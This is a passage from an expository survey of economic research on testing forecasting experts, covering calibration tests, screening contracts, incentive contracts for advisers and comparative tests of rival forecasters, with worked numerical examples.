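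The tester could demand a wider margin, for instance that the forecaster's theory make the data 20 times as probable as the benchmark did. If the days are coin tosses, no theory can achieve this more than 5% of the time. But an expert who knows they are coin tosses can't achieve it either, so the tester would be rejecting a true theory.

Keeping the test secret helps only if the forecaster cannot guess how the tester will choose it. Foster and Vohra point out in their survey that a random choice among tests that each accept the truth is itself a test that accepts the truth. A forecaster that knows the odds can therefore prepare for this combined test. Without knowing the odds, it can't prepare for every such test at once.

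### Forecasts of the next day only

Sandroni's theorem leaves open whether a tester with no deadline could do better. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show that the answer depends on which forecasts the forecaster must give the tester. Most forecasters publish a probability for the next period, wait for the outcome, and publish another, so the tester never sees what they would have forecast if events had gone differently.

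Olszewski and Sandroni start with a very weak test, which compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can pass it without randomizing by saying 50% on the first day, and after that 100% whenever its forecasts have averaged less than the frequency of rain so far and 0% whenever they have averaged more. The sum of its forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than a half, so after 100 days its average is within half a percentage point of the frequency.

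An uninformed expert can also pass stronger tests of this type, but must randomize its forecasts to do so. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that this works with high probability against any test that rarely rejects the true process and uses only the forecasts actually made, even if the tester collects data forever. The result also holds for contracts that pay for a theory and punish its rejection, however severe the punishment. It assumes that a forecaster who fails the test does so at some definite date. Shmaya removed this condition and proved the same result for practically any rule that compares predictions with outcomes.

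To stop forecasters from passing without knowledge, the tester needs forecasts conditional on data nobody has seen yet. Olszewski and Sandroni give the example "If it rains tomorrow, then it will also rain the day after tomorrow." A complete theory contains every such forecast, including forecasts for sequences of weather that will never occur. A human forecaster may be unable to supply a complete theory, or may honestly claim to know each day's chances only the day before. But if the forecaster is a program, a tester with a copy could run it on imagined histories.

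### Tests that an uninformed expert can fail

If the tester has the forecaster's complete theory, some tests accept the truth and resist manipulation. Dekel and Feinberg (2005) proved this first, using the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed such a test without that assumption.

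Pomatto's slides explain the idea with white and black swans, but rain works equally well. The tester considers a run of rainy days that begins at the start of the record, lasts at least *n* days and eventually ends. Under any theory, the probability of such a run shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The tester picks an *n* for which the theory being tested puts this probability below 1%, and rejects the theory if such a run occurs. A true expert therefore has a less than 1% chance of being rejected.

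If the theory is that rain each day is a fair coin toss, *n* is 7. If it is that each day has a 90% chance of rain, *n* is 44. An uninformed expert might choose between these two theories at random, but the tester rejects both if 44 rainy days are followed by a dry one. Choosing from more theories makes the required run longer, but as long as the list is finite, there is a sequence on which the expert is certain to fail.

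A town may never have 44 rainy days in a row, but the stronger tests in this literature leave many more sequences on which the uninformed expert fails. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still expose the expert. But "many" has a technical meaning here that is unrelated to probability. Olszewski and Sandroni prove in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008) that, for any given probability distribution over sequences, an uninformed expert can make the sequences on which it is likely to fail as improbable as it wants.

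The same paper shows that, under any test, an uninformed expert can avoid rejection for any number of periods chosen in advance. If the tester will have ten years of data, for example, the expert can prepare to avoid rejection for eleven. Foster and Vohra's survey adds that the time needed to fail an uninformed forecaster can be extremely long and depends on the forecaster. A true expert also has to wait to pass the rain test, because the tester can never be sure that an unbroken run will not end the next day. A reward for passing and a penalty for failing would in principle deter an uninformed expert that fears the worst case, but few people would be deterred by a penalty that might not come in their lifetime.

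### Ruling out some processes in advance

A tester who knows something about the process can do much better with only a month of next-day forecasts. In the earlier example of the town, each day has either a 90% or a 10% chance of rain. Suppose the forecaster must announce one of these probabilities each morning, and passes if its forecasts assign the weather record a higher probability than coin tosses would. Over 30 days, the weather must go the way the forecast leaned at least 22 times. An informed forecaster expects to be right on 27 days and passes 99.8% of the time. If the two kinds of day are equally likely and come in random order, an uninformed forecaster is right half the time on average, whatever its strategy, and passes 0.8% of the time.

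In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto proves that a finite test can separate informed from uninformed experts exactly when some average of the permitted processes is almost perfectly distinguishable, given enough data, from every one of them. Such an average gives the forecasts of an observer who doesn't know which permitted process is at work. In the town, it can be 50% every day, which is not a permitted forecast. If the average were permitted, an uninformed expert could announce it and pass. When such a test exists, the best one has the same form as the test in the town. For a given amount of data and risk of rejecting a true expert, no other kind of test is harder to manipulate than a suitable comparison with the observer's forecasts.

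Forecasts are testable if the process is known to be a Markov chain, in which tomorrow's chances depend only on today's state. The same is true if events far apart in time are known to be almost independent, provided enough of the permitted theories still give different forecasts for the distant future. But knowing only that the first day's chance of rain is below 25% or above 75% doesn't make forecasts testable if the chances on later days are unrestricted.

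A negative result by Pomatto matters for experts who promise modest improvements on a standard model. Economists often allow for error in such a model by considering all processes within a fixed statistical distance of it. Pomatto shows that limiting the truth to these processes does not make forecasts testable. An uninformed expert can announce the standard model itself, and the truth is too close to it for even an endless record to reliably tell the two apart.

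Other restrictions help only partly. A process is exchangeable if the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Olszewski and Sandroni's result on delay still applies if the tester knows that the process is exchangeable. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test for such processes that resists manipulation, but acknowledges that the result doesn't establish how likely the test is to expose an uninformed expert.

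Every restriction also makes the tester reject any expert whose true forecasts fall outside it. If the town did occasionally have a day with a 50% chance of rain, an expert who correctly said so would fail the test. The tester therefore has to know enough about the subject to rule processes out, though it doesn't need to know which of the remaining ones is true.

### Calibrated forecasts that mislead

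An informed expert can also abuse a calibration test. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities and has a stake in what the client does. The client follows the forecasts only as long as they stay calibrated, so the expert can't exaggerate for long. If the true chance of rain is 80% on half the days and 20% on the others, forecasts of 100% and 0% will fail the test. But the expert can make its forecasts less informative and still pass. Suppose it forecasts 60% with probability 2/3 and 40% with probability 1/3 on each 80% day, and does the reverse on each 20% day. It then rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast and 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, so the forecasts are calibrated.

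Jain and Perchet prove that, for processes whose statistical behaviour is stable over time, a calibrated forecaster can do no more than this kind of blurring. Blurring can still be profitable. Suppose an analyst earns a commission whenever an investor buys an asset, and the investor buys if the forecast chance of a rise is at least 60%. The true chance is 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest. An honest analyst makes a sale on half the days. A strategic analyst forecasts 60% on all the 80% days and on a randomly chosen half of the 20% days, and forecasts 20% on the remaining days. The asset rises on 60% of the days with the higher forecast, so the analyst is calibrated and makes a sale on three days out of four. If the investor breaks even at a 60% chance, these purchases earn the investor nothing on average.

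In Jain and Perchet's application, a financial platform knows that the chance of a good market day is either 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer as they look for more information. For some values of these two benefits, the platform does best to announce 15% and 85%. It does this by giving the wrong one of the two on one day in nine. Brier's penalty rises from 0.0475 to 0.1275, but a user who doesn't know how predictable the market is can't tell that the higher figure is avoidable.

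An uninformed platform can also stay calibrated by using Foster and Vohra's method. Jain and Perchet conclude that the benefit of knowledge to a strategic expert is greater profit from slanted forecasts. The client has some protection, because acting on calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as repeating any single action every day. The investor who could have stayed out of the market receives exactly this minimum.

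## Conditions under which a contract separates informed from uninformed experts

Olszewski and Sandroni's impossibility result concerns a buyer who cannot rule out any probability and wants to attract every informed expert, even one whose knowledge would not change the buyer's decision. Barreras and Riascos show that if the buyer can hire several experts at once, a simple contract can attract informed experts and no others. With a single expert, the buyer has to be able to rule out some probabilities or accept that the contract will not attract every informed expert.

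### Ruling out some probabilities

Babaioff and colleagues assume that only some probabilities are possible, and that the buyer and the uninformed expert agree on how likely each one is. Suppose the chance of rain is 25% on half of days and 75% on the other half, and everyone knows this. The buyer asks the expert to predict rain or dry weather, pays 1 if the prediction is right, and charges 2 if it is wrong.

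| Expert | Chance of being right | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 75% | 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 |
| Uninformed | 50% | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 |

Only the informed expert signs the contract. Choosing a prediction by coin toss doesn't help the uninformed expert, because either prediction has an even chance of being right.

Like the earlier contract based on Brier's penalty, this one fails if some days have a 50% chance of rain, because the informed expert then also expects to lose 0.5. A more generous or elaborate contract would not help. An expert who knows that the chance is 50% and one who estimates 50% only for lack of information expect the same pay from every possible report, so any contract that one would accept, the other would accept too.

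The average of the possible probabilities does not have to be 50%, but it must not be one of the possible probabilities itself. Suppose the chance of rain is 10% on six days out of ten, 50% on three and 90% on one. The average is 30%, which is never the true chance, so the buyer can ask whether today's chance is above or below 30% and offer these terms:

| Report | If it rains | If it stays dry |
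|---|---|---|
| Above 30% | 6 | −4 |
| Below 30% | −8 | 2 |

An informed expert expects to earn 1 on a 10% day, 1 on a 50% day and 5 on a 90% day. An uninformed expert, which knows only the average, expects to lose 1 whichever report it makes.

Babaioff and colleagues express their conditions in terms of convexity. A set of probabilities is convex if it contains every average of its members. The set of all probabilities from 25% to 75% is convex, so it always contains the uninformed expert's estimate. The set that contains only 25% and 75% is not convex, because it leaves out averages such as 50%.

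They also argue that the buyer loses little by failing to attract the remaining informed experts. A buyer who would have acted on a 50% chance anyway gains nothing from an expert who confirms it. In their view, knowing a hidden probability does not by itself make an expert valuable, and a buyer who tries to attract only valuable experts can screen out the uninformed.

The contract depends on the buyer and the experts agreeing on how common each kind of day is. An uninformed expert who felt more than 83% sure that today was a 75% day would expect to gain and would sign. The buyer also needs to know how far apart the possible chances are. If they were 45% and 55%, a penalty of 2 would deter informed experts too, and only a penalty between 1 and about 1.22 would separate them from the uninformed. A manufacturer might know this much about parts that come from either a sound batch or a faulty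 one, but a buyer of election forecasts probably would not.

### Experts who can learn

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (revised December 2026), the economists Whitmeyer and Zhang redefine a genuine expert as someone who may start out knowing no more than anyone else but, unlike an uninformed expert, can do research after signing the contract. As evidence that this ability matters, they cite a 2020 study by Atanasov and colleagues of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Forecasters who made more frequent revisions looked up more information and became more accurate over time, although their first forecasts were no better than other people's.

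Under the contract, the expert receives a payment *u*, names an outcome that it claims is impossible, and pays a penalty *d* if that outcome occurs. Few outcomes are impossible, so the expert does best to name the one it considers least likely.

Whitmeyer and Zhang illustrate the idea with a pilot study. Suppose a medical treatment is about to enter a clinical trial. Under one theory of how the treatment works, the trial has a 75% chance of success, and under another it has a 25% chance. A genuine expert can run a separate pilot study, which points to the correct theory 75% of the time. The expert then names the outcome that the study makes less likely. That outcome has a 25% chance of occurring if the study was right and a 75% chance if it was wrong. The expert therefore pays the penalty with probability 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%.

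Let the payment be 15.5, the penalty 32 and the cost of the study 1. Two experts who both think success and failure equally likely now face different prospects:

| Expert | Chance of paying the penalty | Expected gain from signing |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 50% | 15.5 − 16 = −0.5 |
| Genuine, with the pilot study | 37.5% | 15.5 − 12 − 1 = 2.5 |

The genuine expert can expect at least 2.5 whatever its initial belief, because the 37.5% does not depend on that belief. If it already considers one outcome less than about 40.6% likely, it can expect even more by skipping the study and naming that outcome.

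The general result, Theorem 1, relies on a condition that Whitmeyer and Zhang call Assumption A. Each of the experts who find the contract least attractive (in the example, those close to even odds) must have access to a study that lowers the chance of paying the penalty by at least a fixed amount ε and costs no more than a fixed amount *K*. Under this condition, the buyer can find a payment and a penalty that every genuine expert accepts and that an uninformed expert rejects for at least one belief it might hold.

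The proof sets the penalty above *K*/ε, so that the study reduces the expert's expected penalty by more than it costs. It then sets the payment slightly below what an expert with the least favourable belief would need to sign without a study. Experts with firmer beliefs sign because they are unlikely to pay the penalty, and the others sign because they can do research. In the pilot-study example, research costs 1 and lowers the chance of paying the penalty by 12.5 percentage points at even odds, so the penalty must exceed 8. If limited liability caps the penalty at 8 or less, the contract cannot separate informed from uninformed experts.

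This is a weak form of screening. With a payment of 15.5 and a penalty of 32, the contract deters only uninformed experts who estimate the probability of success at between about 48.4% and 51.6%. An uninformed expert who is certain of the more optimistic theory signs because it expects to gain 7.5, even though it will lose 8.5 on average if the pessimistic theory is true.

The buyer can widen the range by lowering the payment or raising the penalty, though only up to a point:

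| Penalty | Lowest payment that every genuine expert accepts | Uninformed expert signs if it thinks one outcome is less likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | signs whatever it believes |
| 16 | 7 | 43.8% |
| 32 | 13 | 40.6% |
| 100 | 38.5 | 38.5% |
| 1,000 | 376 | 37.6% |

Even an enormous penalty cannot push the threshold below 37.5%, which is the genuine expert's own chance of paying after the study.

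Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter an uninformed expert at every belief and still attract a genuine one. A genuine expert's research leaves it with some belief about the outcome, and an uninformed expert could have held the same belief from the start. If the contract were unattractive at every such belief, the genuine expert would know in advance that no research result could make signing worthwhile.

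The contract deters the very cautious expert in Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem, who judges an offer by its worst case. That expert's best strategy is to choose between naming success and failure by tossing a coin, which loses 0.5 on average under either theory. The contract does not protect the buyer from uninformed experts who are confident, and these may be more common.

Like the contract for rain, this one works only if there is a gap in the possible probabilities. If a third theory gave the trial exactly a 50% chance of success, an expert who was almost certain of that theory would gain almost nothing from even a perfect study, so would decline the contract. But the buyer no longer needs to know how likely each theory is, and the contract also attracts a genuine expert whose initial estimate is 50%.

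The buyer needs to know roughly what research costs. If the pilot study cost more than 3.5, an expert at even odds would decline the contract with a payment of 15.5 and a penalty of 32. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that no single contract works for every possible cost.

This idea of expertise suits an AI system that can search databases or run experiments, but an uninformed expert can usually do some research too. If it could lower its chance of paying from 50% to 48% at no cost, it would expect to gain 15.5 − 15.36 = 0.14 and would sign. The buyer could respond by lowering the payment to 14, so that the uninformed expert expects to lose 1.36 while the genuine expert still expects to gain 1. According to Whitmeyer and Zhang, screening remains possible as long as genuine experts can lower their risk sufficiently more than uninformed ones can.

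### Imitating large penalties over time

The clinical trial contract works only if the expert can pay a large penalty. In *Calibrated Incentive Contracts*, Chassang (2011) considers an agent who gives investment advice over many periods and can never owe money for bad results. Chassang starts with an ideal contract that ignores this limit, then imitates that contract.

The ideal contract compares the agent's choice with a default investment that the investor would have made alone. With a 20% share, the agent receives 2 if its choice earns 10 more than the default and pays 2 if its choice earns 10 less. An uninformed agent cannot beat the default on average, so it can't expect to profit. Chassang also proves that if the ideal amount of research costs at most 4% of the extra returns it brings, a 20% share guarantees the investor at least two thirds of the greatest possible surplus, and that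 no other contract can guarantee more.

To imitate this contract without charging the agent for losses, the investor adjusts both the agent's pay and the fraction of the money that follows its advice. The investor keeps two tallies:

- The overpayment is the amount by which the agent's total pay exceeds 20% of what its advice has actually earned above the default.
- The forgone gain is the most that the investor could have added, over any stretch of time up to the present, by following the advice in full.

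The agent receives nothing while it is overpaid, and 20% of any gain otherwise. The fraction of the money that follows its advice is F / (F + P), where F is 20% of the forgone gain and P is the overpayment.

Suppose the agent received 10 after its advice earned 50, and the advice then lost 30. The advice has now earned 20 overall, which entitles the agent to 4, so the agent is overpaid by 6. If the forgone gain is 10, the investor follows the advice with 2 ÷ (6 + 2) = 25% of the money. If the forgone gain were 30, the fraction would be 6 ÷ (6 + 6) = 50%. The investor therefore follows an agent with less and less of the money if it keeps giving bad advice, and gradually with more if its advice recovers.

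The word "calibrated" in the paper's title means that the investor adjusts the contract to match the ideal one, not that forecasts match observed frequencies. But the mathematics is closely related to how a forecaster with no knowledge can use two tallies to pass a calibration test. Chassang proves that the tallies grow no faster than the square root of the number of periods, whatever happens in the market. After 10,000 days, for example, the forgone gain is at most 100 times the largest difference that one day's advice could make.

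That error is small in the long run but can matter for years. *Calibrated Incentive Contracts, Supplementary Material* (Chassang, 2013) simulates an agent who must decide at the start whether to pay for research. Under the ideal contract, a 15% share is enough to make the research worthwhile. The contract that imitates it needs a 30% share if it lasts 1,000 days and a 25% share if it lasts 2,000.

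In another simulation, the contract limited the investor's loss between day 400 and day 1,000 to about 30. Following the agent's advice in full would have lost about 100. Many hedge funds instead use a high-water mark, under which the manager earns a fee only when total gains reach a new peak. A manager who gains 1 a day for 600 days and then loses 1 a day for 300 days keeps fees on the full 600, although the investors are only 300 ahead.

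Chassang also proves that the calibrated contract protects the investor from a temporary breakdown, such as one caused by faulty data or a bribe. In the long run, the investor earns almost as much as if the default had replaced the agent's choices during any such period that lost money. This would help a buyer of AI services who worries that an update might make a reliable system temporarily worse.

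An uninformed agent can still profit from the contract as described so far, because it shares in lucky gains and never pays for losses. Chassang keeps such agents out with a small entry fee and a hurdle. The agent collects its rewards only while its total gain is above the hurdle, which rises with the number and size of its bets. The hurdle grows slightly faster than the gains that luck alone is likely to produce. At one possible setting, the expected total time an uninformed agent spends above the hurdle is less than a tenth of one period, however long the contract lasts. A fee equal to 10% of the largest possible reward for one period is then enough to make the agent decline. A higher hurdle would allow an even smaller fee.

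The hurdle is also hard for skilled agents to clear. Suppose each bet either doubles or loses its stake, and the investor follows every bet in full. At the same setting, an agent must be ahead by about 195 stakes after 1,000 bets, which requires being right about 60% of the time. After 10,000 bets it must be ahead by 676 stakes, which requires being right about 53% of the time. An agent that is right 55% of the time would need about 4,300 bets before its expected gain reached the hurdle. An entry fee and a hurdle therefore suit an AI system that makes thousands of quick predictions better than one that makes a few important ones.

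This result seems to contradict Foster and Young's finding that deposits deter skilled fund managers as well as unskilled ones. Chassang attributes the difference to private saving, since Foster and Young's skilled managers could earn a high return on the money a deposit ties up. Chassang's model rules this out, and its agents don't mind waiting for their pay.

Chassang's investor also sees each position the agent proposes. Foster and Young's option seller could lose everything in any year, so each year's bet raises the hurdle as much as betting the entire fund on a coin toss would. If the seller invests the same amount each year, ten good years at 11.1% bring total gains of 1.1 times that amount, while the hurdle reaches about 18 times that amount. An investor who saw only the returns could not set the hurdle this way.

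### Protection without identification

Chassang's ideal contract rewards an agent for improving the investor's returns rather than for forecasting accurately. Suppose one asset always earns between 1% and 100%, and another earns nothing or loses up to 99%. An agent who knew the exact returns in advance could collect large payments under a proper scoring rule. But Chassang points out that the forecasts would be worthless to the investor, who would have bought the better asset anyway.

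A buyer who cares only about the quality of decisions may not need to know who is informed. Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, look for a menu of contracts that meets two conditions. If the expert is informed, the buyer should do almost as well as if the expert were honest and charged only what it could earn elsewhere. If the expert is uninformed, it may still sign a contract, but the buyer should do almost as well as with no expert at all.

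Their menu meets both conditions even if the buyer cannot rule out any probability, as long as everyone is infinitely patient. The expert first chooses a grace period, during which the buyer cannot dismiss it. After that, the buyer dismisses the expert for good once the average benefit of following its forecasts falls below what the expert could earn elsewhere. Until then, the expert receives that amount plus a small share of any further benefit. If it could earn 1 a day elsewhere and its forecasts are worth 5 a day to the buyer, a 2% share of the difference brings its daily pay to 1.08, and the buyer keeps 3.92.

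The bonus gives an informed expert a reason to be honest, and the grace period prevents the buyer from dismissing a good expert after an unlucky start. But an uninformed expert could choose a grace period of 1,000 days and give bad advice throughout. Olszewski and Peski can treat this as harmless only because they average payoffs over an endless future, and a finite loss doesn't change that average.

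For buyers who care more about the near future, they find that no menu fully meets both conditions. If the parties are very patient but not infinitely so, the answer depends on whether the buyer can hire the expert for some periods and not others. Their example covers two days. The buyer gains 6 by acting on a correct prediction, loses 12 by acting on a wrong one, and gets nothing by playing safe. The expert could earn 1 a day elsewhere. In terms of rain, two kinds of informed expert cause the problem:

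- Expert A knows that the first day is a toss-up, and that rain on the first day guarantees rain on the second. If the first day is dry, the second is also a toss-up.
- Expert B knows that it will rain on both days.

If dismissal is final, the buyer has to employ A on the first day to get its advice on the second. After a dry first day, the buyer has gained nothing and can safely pay almost nothing. A then goes back to its other work and ends up with 1 instead of 2, so it needs about 3 after a wet first day to make up for this. But B can sign the same contract and be sure of receiving 3 for work it would have done for 2. The problem disappears if the buyer can wait and hire A for the second day only after a wet first day.

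Olszewski and Peski also describe an arrangement in which the expert makes a recommendation every day and receives its fee only when the buyer follows it. The buyer can use a theorem that Hannan published in 1957 to decide, from past results, when to follow the advice. In the long run, the buyer does about as well as by always following the expert or always ignoring it, whichever is better. This seems practical for software, which can produce unused recommendations at little cost. The buyer must still be able to work out afterwards what each recommendation would have earned.

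In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya apply a similar idea to tests. Their decision maker already has a theory of how events unfold and must decide whether to replace it with an expert's. They construct a test that is guaranteed to pass a true theory and passes a false one only if adopting it would cause no substantial harm.

Suppose the decision maker believes that each day has a 50% chance of rain. A false theory that puts the chance at 90% every day will fail the test if it rains on only half of the days. A theory that differs from the decision maker's own only in the first ten days may pass even if it is false, but a patient decision maker loses little by following it. Olszewski and Peski note that the test gives a result only after an infinitely long record, and that it measures harm by the decision maker's original theory. If that theory is badly wrong, a false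 theory that seems harmless may in fact be harmful.

The protection may also be weaker for a group than for an individual. Echenique and Shmaya consider a society whose members start with different theories and each apply such a test. With some versions of the test, the society collectively rejects most theories, including true ones. With others, it accepts the true theories and rejects the false ones.

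## Comparing experts with one another

A buyer who can consult two forecasters only has to decide which is better, not whether either is right. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, argue that asking which is better is often more natural, because a buyer who dismisses a lone expert must rely on their own beliefs, which may be worse.

A second expert also removes the main obstacle in the theorems about single experts. In those theorems, Nature can't expose a forecaster who always says 50% by tossing a coin each day to choose between a 20% and an 80% chance of rain, because the forecaster still looks correct. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) point out in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that this changes when a rival knows which probability Nature chose. It rains on about 20% of the days when the rival says 20% and about 80% of the days when the rival says 80%,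 so the tester can see that 50% was wrong on both kinds of day.

### Checking each pair of forecasts

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) turns this idea into a cross-calibration test, which checks outcomes separately for each combination of forecasts. If one expert puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% whenever another puts it at 30%, the frequency of rises in those periods cannot match both.

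Suppose an informed expert knows that each day's chance of rain is either 80% or 20%. A rival knows only the season, and says 60% in the wet season and 40% in the dry one. Their record over 600 days might look like this:

| | Rival says 60% | Rival says 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Informed expert says 80% | 200 days, rain on 160 (80%) | 100 days, rain on 80 (80%) |
| Informed expert says 20% | 100 days, rain on 20 (20%) | 200 days, rain on 40 (20%) |

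Both pass the ordinary calibration test. It rains on 180 of the 300 days for which the rival forecast 60%, and on 120 of the 300 for which it forecast 40%. But in all four cells of the table, the informed expert is right and the rival is wrong.

In the full test, each forecaster names a range, such as 30–40%, instead of an exact probability. A forecaster passes if, for every pair of ranges that keeps recurring, the long-run frequency of rain on the days with that pair lies within the range it named. Feinberg and Stewart prove that an informed expert always passes, whatever the others do. An uninformed expert tested alongside an informed one can pass only if, from some day onwards, it always names the same range as the informed expert or a neighbouring one. Whatever strategy it uses, it is certain to fail under all but a "small" set of true processes. As with the single-expert tests that resist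 manipulation, "small" is a technical term unrelated to probability. The test will usually expose the uninformed expert in finite time, but there may be no time limit that holds for every process.

The guarantee is weaker if no expert is informed, because an uninformed expert who knows the other experts' strategies can still pass. Feinberg and Stewart therefore propose a stricter test whose ranges don't share a boundary. Two experts can both pass it only if they name the same range on all but finitely many days. Uninformed experts need random choices to stay calibrated, and two who choose independently will keep disagreeing. If they stop randomising, they are following a fixed rule, which will fail on some weather sequences. So at most one uninformed expert passes, except again on a small set of weather sequences. The buyer still cannot assume that the expert who passes is informed.

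The stricter test also rejects some true experts. If the chance of rain rises towards 10% but never reaches it, an expert who correctly says "below 10%" every day will fail, because the long-run frequency is exactly 10%.

Both experts must also make their random choices independently. Feinberg and Stewart note that if the experts can coordinate, they can act as one expert and pass the test. For example, two forecasters could both use Foster and Vohra's randomised method with the same random draws. Their forecasts would never differ, so the tester could only check calibration, as with a single forecaster.

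### Comparing likelihoods

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test instead multiplies, for each expert, the probabilities that expert gave to what actually happened, and picks the expert with the higher product. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give an example in which a fair coin decides whether it rains, one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. After five rainy and five dry days, the ratio of the products is (0.6 × 0.4)⁵ ÷ (0.1 × 0.9)⁵, or about 135 to 1. They convert this ratio into a confidence of 135/136, or about 99%, that the 60% forecaster is better. Both forecasters are wrong, and in the long run someone who always said 50% would beat them both, so a buyer who learns only which vendor is better may still be choosing between two bad ones.

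If one expert knows the truth, the comparison can be quick. According to Feinberg and Stewart, an uninformed expert is unlikely to win Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test unless its forecasts are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods, which is the same for every strategy. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove a similar result for their own test. If the tester ignores days on which the two forecasts are similar, the test gives the right verdict with high probability within a fixed number of days, whatever the true process.

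Small differences between forecasts are harder to judge. Suppose one expert forecasts a 100% chance of rain every day, and another forecasts 99% on the first day and 100% after that. If the second expert is right, there is a 99% chance that it rains on the first day. The first expert's product then stays higher forever, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test picks the wrong expert.

This example comes from an earlier paper, *On comparison of experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017), which sets conditions for a sensible comparison. It should treat the experts alike and never prefer a rival to an expert who knows the true process. If events occur that only one expert thought possible, it should at least sometimes prefer that expert. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that essentially only one test meets all these conditions. It gives a verdict only if the ratio of the products grows without limit. In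 the example the ratio stays at 1.01, so there is no verdict. Their later version, which reports a level of confidence, would put the 100% forecaster ahead by only 50.25% to 49.75%.

Cross-calibration fails the last condition because it ignores any finite number of days. Suppose one expert is certain of rain every day, and another is certain that the first day will be dry and every later day wet. If the first day is dry and the rest are wet, both experts pass, even though the first day refuted the expert who predicted rain every day.

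*Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. As Barreras and Riascos summarise it, two uninformed experts can independently pass a comparative test even if the tester has endless data. The results above rest on different assumptions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume that one expert is informed, so the tester only has to find out which. Feinberg and Stewart observe that the likelihood test cannot prevent manipulation when every expert is choosing forecasts strategically. Their own stricter test can, probably because it does not require that a true expert always pass. The single-expert impossibility results depend on that requirement. A buyer with two vendors therefore needs either to have a reason to think that one of them is informed or to be willing to reject some informed vendors.

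### A contract that needs only one outcome

Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that works with a single event and doesn't assume that an informed expert is present. It pays each expert the rival's Brier penalty minus the expert's own, plus a small bonus. An informed expert does best by reporting honestly. Its expected penalty is then no higher than its rival's, so it expects to earn at least the bonus.

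Suppose an uninformed expert thinks a 25% and a 75% chance of rain are both plausible, and the bonus is 0.05. Its safest report is 50%.

| Expert | Rival | Expert's expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Informed | 0.05 |
| Informed | Says 50% | 0.0625 + 0.05 = 0.1125 |
| Uninformed, says 50% | Informed | −0.0625 + 0.05 = −0.0125 |
| Uninformed, says 50% | Says 50% | 0.05 |

An uninformed expert that judges the contract by its worst case declines, because the rival might be informed. Choosing a report at random would only increase its expected loss. The same contract works even if the buyer can't rule out any probability. In that case, any contract with a single expert that all informed experts accept fails to screen out uninformed ones. With two experts, an uninformed expert that says 50% may face an informed rival on a day when rain is certain. It would then expect to lose 0.25 before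 the bonus, so any bonus below 0.25 deters it. If both experts sign, the differences in their penalties cancel out and the buyer pays only the two bonuses.

Barreras and Riascos's proof sets the bonus at half the squared distance between two plausible forecasts, which is 0.125 in the example. That is too large, because an uninformed expert could forecast 50% and expect to gain at least 0.0625. The bonus has to be below a quarter of the squared distance, which is 0.0625 in the example.

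Barreras and Riascos extend the contract to experts who are only partly informed. If one expert knows the chance of rain to within 5 percentage points and another to within 20, their worst expected losses against a perfectly informed rival are 0.0025 and 0.04. A bonus of 0.01 attracts the better expert and deters the other. But the buyer needs to know roughly how precise each expert is.

The contract also depends on each expert's uncertainty about the other. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge that uninformed experts with identical forecasts can always secure a positive payment, as in the last row of the table. The contract also relies on uninformed experts being extremely cautious. If an uninformed expert judged the contract by its average pay and assumed that an uninformed rival would forecast 50%, it would sign if it thought the chance of facing an informed rival was below 80%.

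### When nobody sees the result of rejected advice

So far, the tester could check every forecast against the same outcome. But a client who follows advice seldom learns what would have happened under a different recommendation. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and an adviser, such as a government and its opposition. In each period both choose an option, but the public sees only the result of the decision-maker's choice. One of the two knows everything the other knows and has extra information that leads to better decisions. The public wants to find out which one, and each cares only about being chosen as the better informed.

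Babichenko focuses on scoring tests, which give each period a score based on the two choices and the visible result. The decision-maker wins if the average score is positive, and the adviser wins if it is negative. A rule fixed in advance settles ties.

If both parties choose at the same time, a scoring test can identify the better-informed one. With two options, the decision-maker gains the value of the option they choose if the adviser recommends the same one, and loses that value otherwise. Suppose everyone knows that option A is worth 9 and option B is worth 1. If the decision-maker usually chose A, the adviser would recommend B, and the decision-maker would usually lose 9. The decision-maker can guarantee an average score of zero only by choosing A 10% of the time.

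Suppose that the better option changes at random and only the adviser knows which it is. To avoid a negative score, the decision-maker would have to choose A 10% of the time when A is better and 90% of the time when B is better, but it can't tell these cases apart. An adviser that exploits this can make the decision-maker lose at least 4 per period on average. A decision-maker that knows more than the adviser can guarantee a score of zero, so it wins under the rule for ties.

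Getting this information greatly reduces the public's welfare. When A is known to be worth 9, the decision-maker's choices bring an average of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, whereas always choosing A would bring 9. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more of the attainable welfare than the half that a coin toss would achieve.

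If one party sees the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test can, in general, identify the better-informed party. The exception is a decision-maker who accepts or rejects a series of projects after hearing the adviser's recommendation. Suppose half of the projects would gain 10 and the rest would lose 10, while rejecting a project brings zero. The test scores a rejected project as zero. For an accepted project, it adds 10 if the adviser's recommendation was wrong and subtracts 10 if it was right, and the adviser wins ties.

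- If only the adviser can recognise good projects, its recommendations are always right. The decision-maker loses 10 whenever it accepts a project, so it can do no better than reject them all. The score is then zero and the adviser wins.
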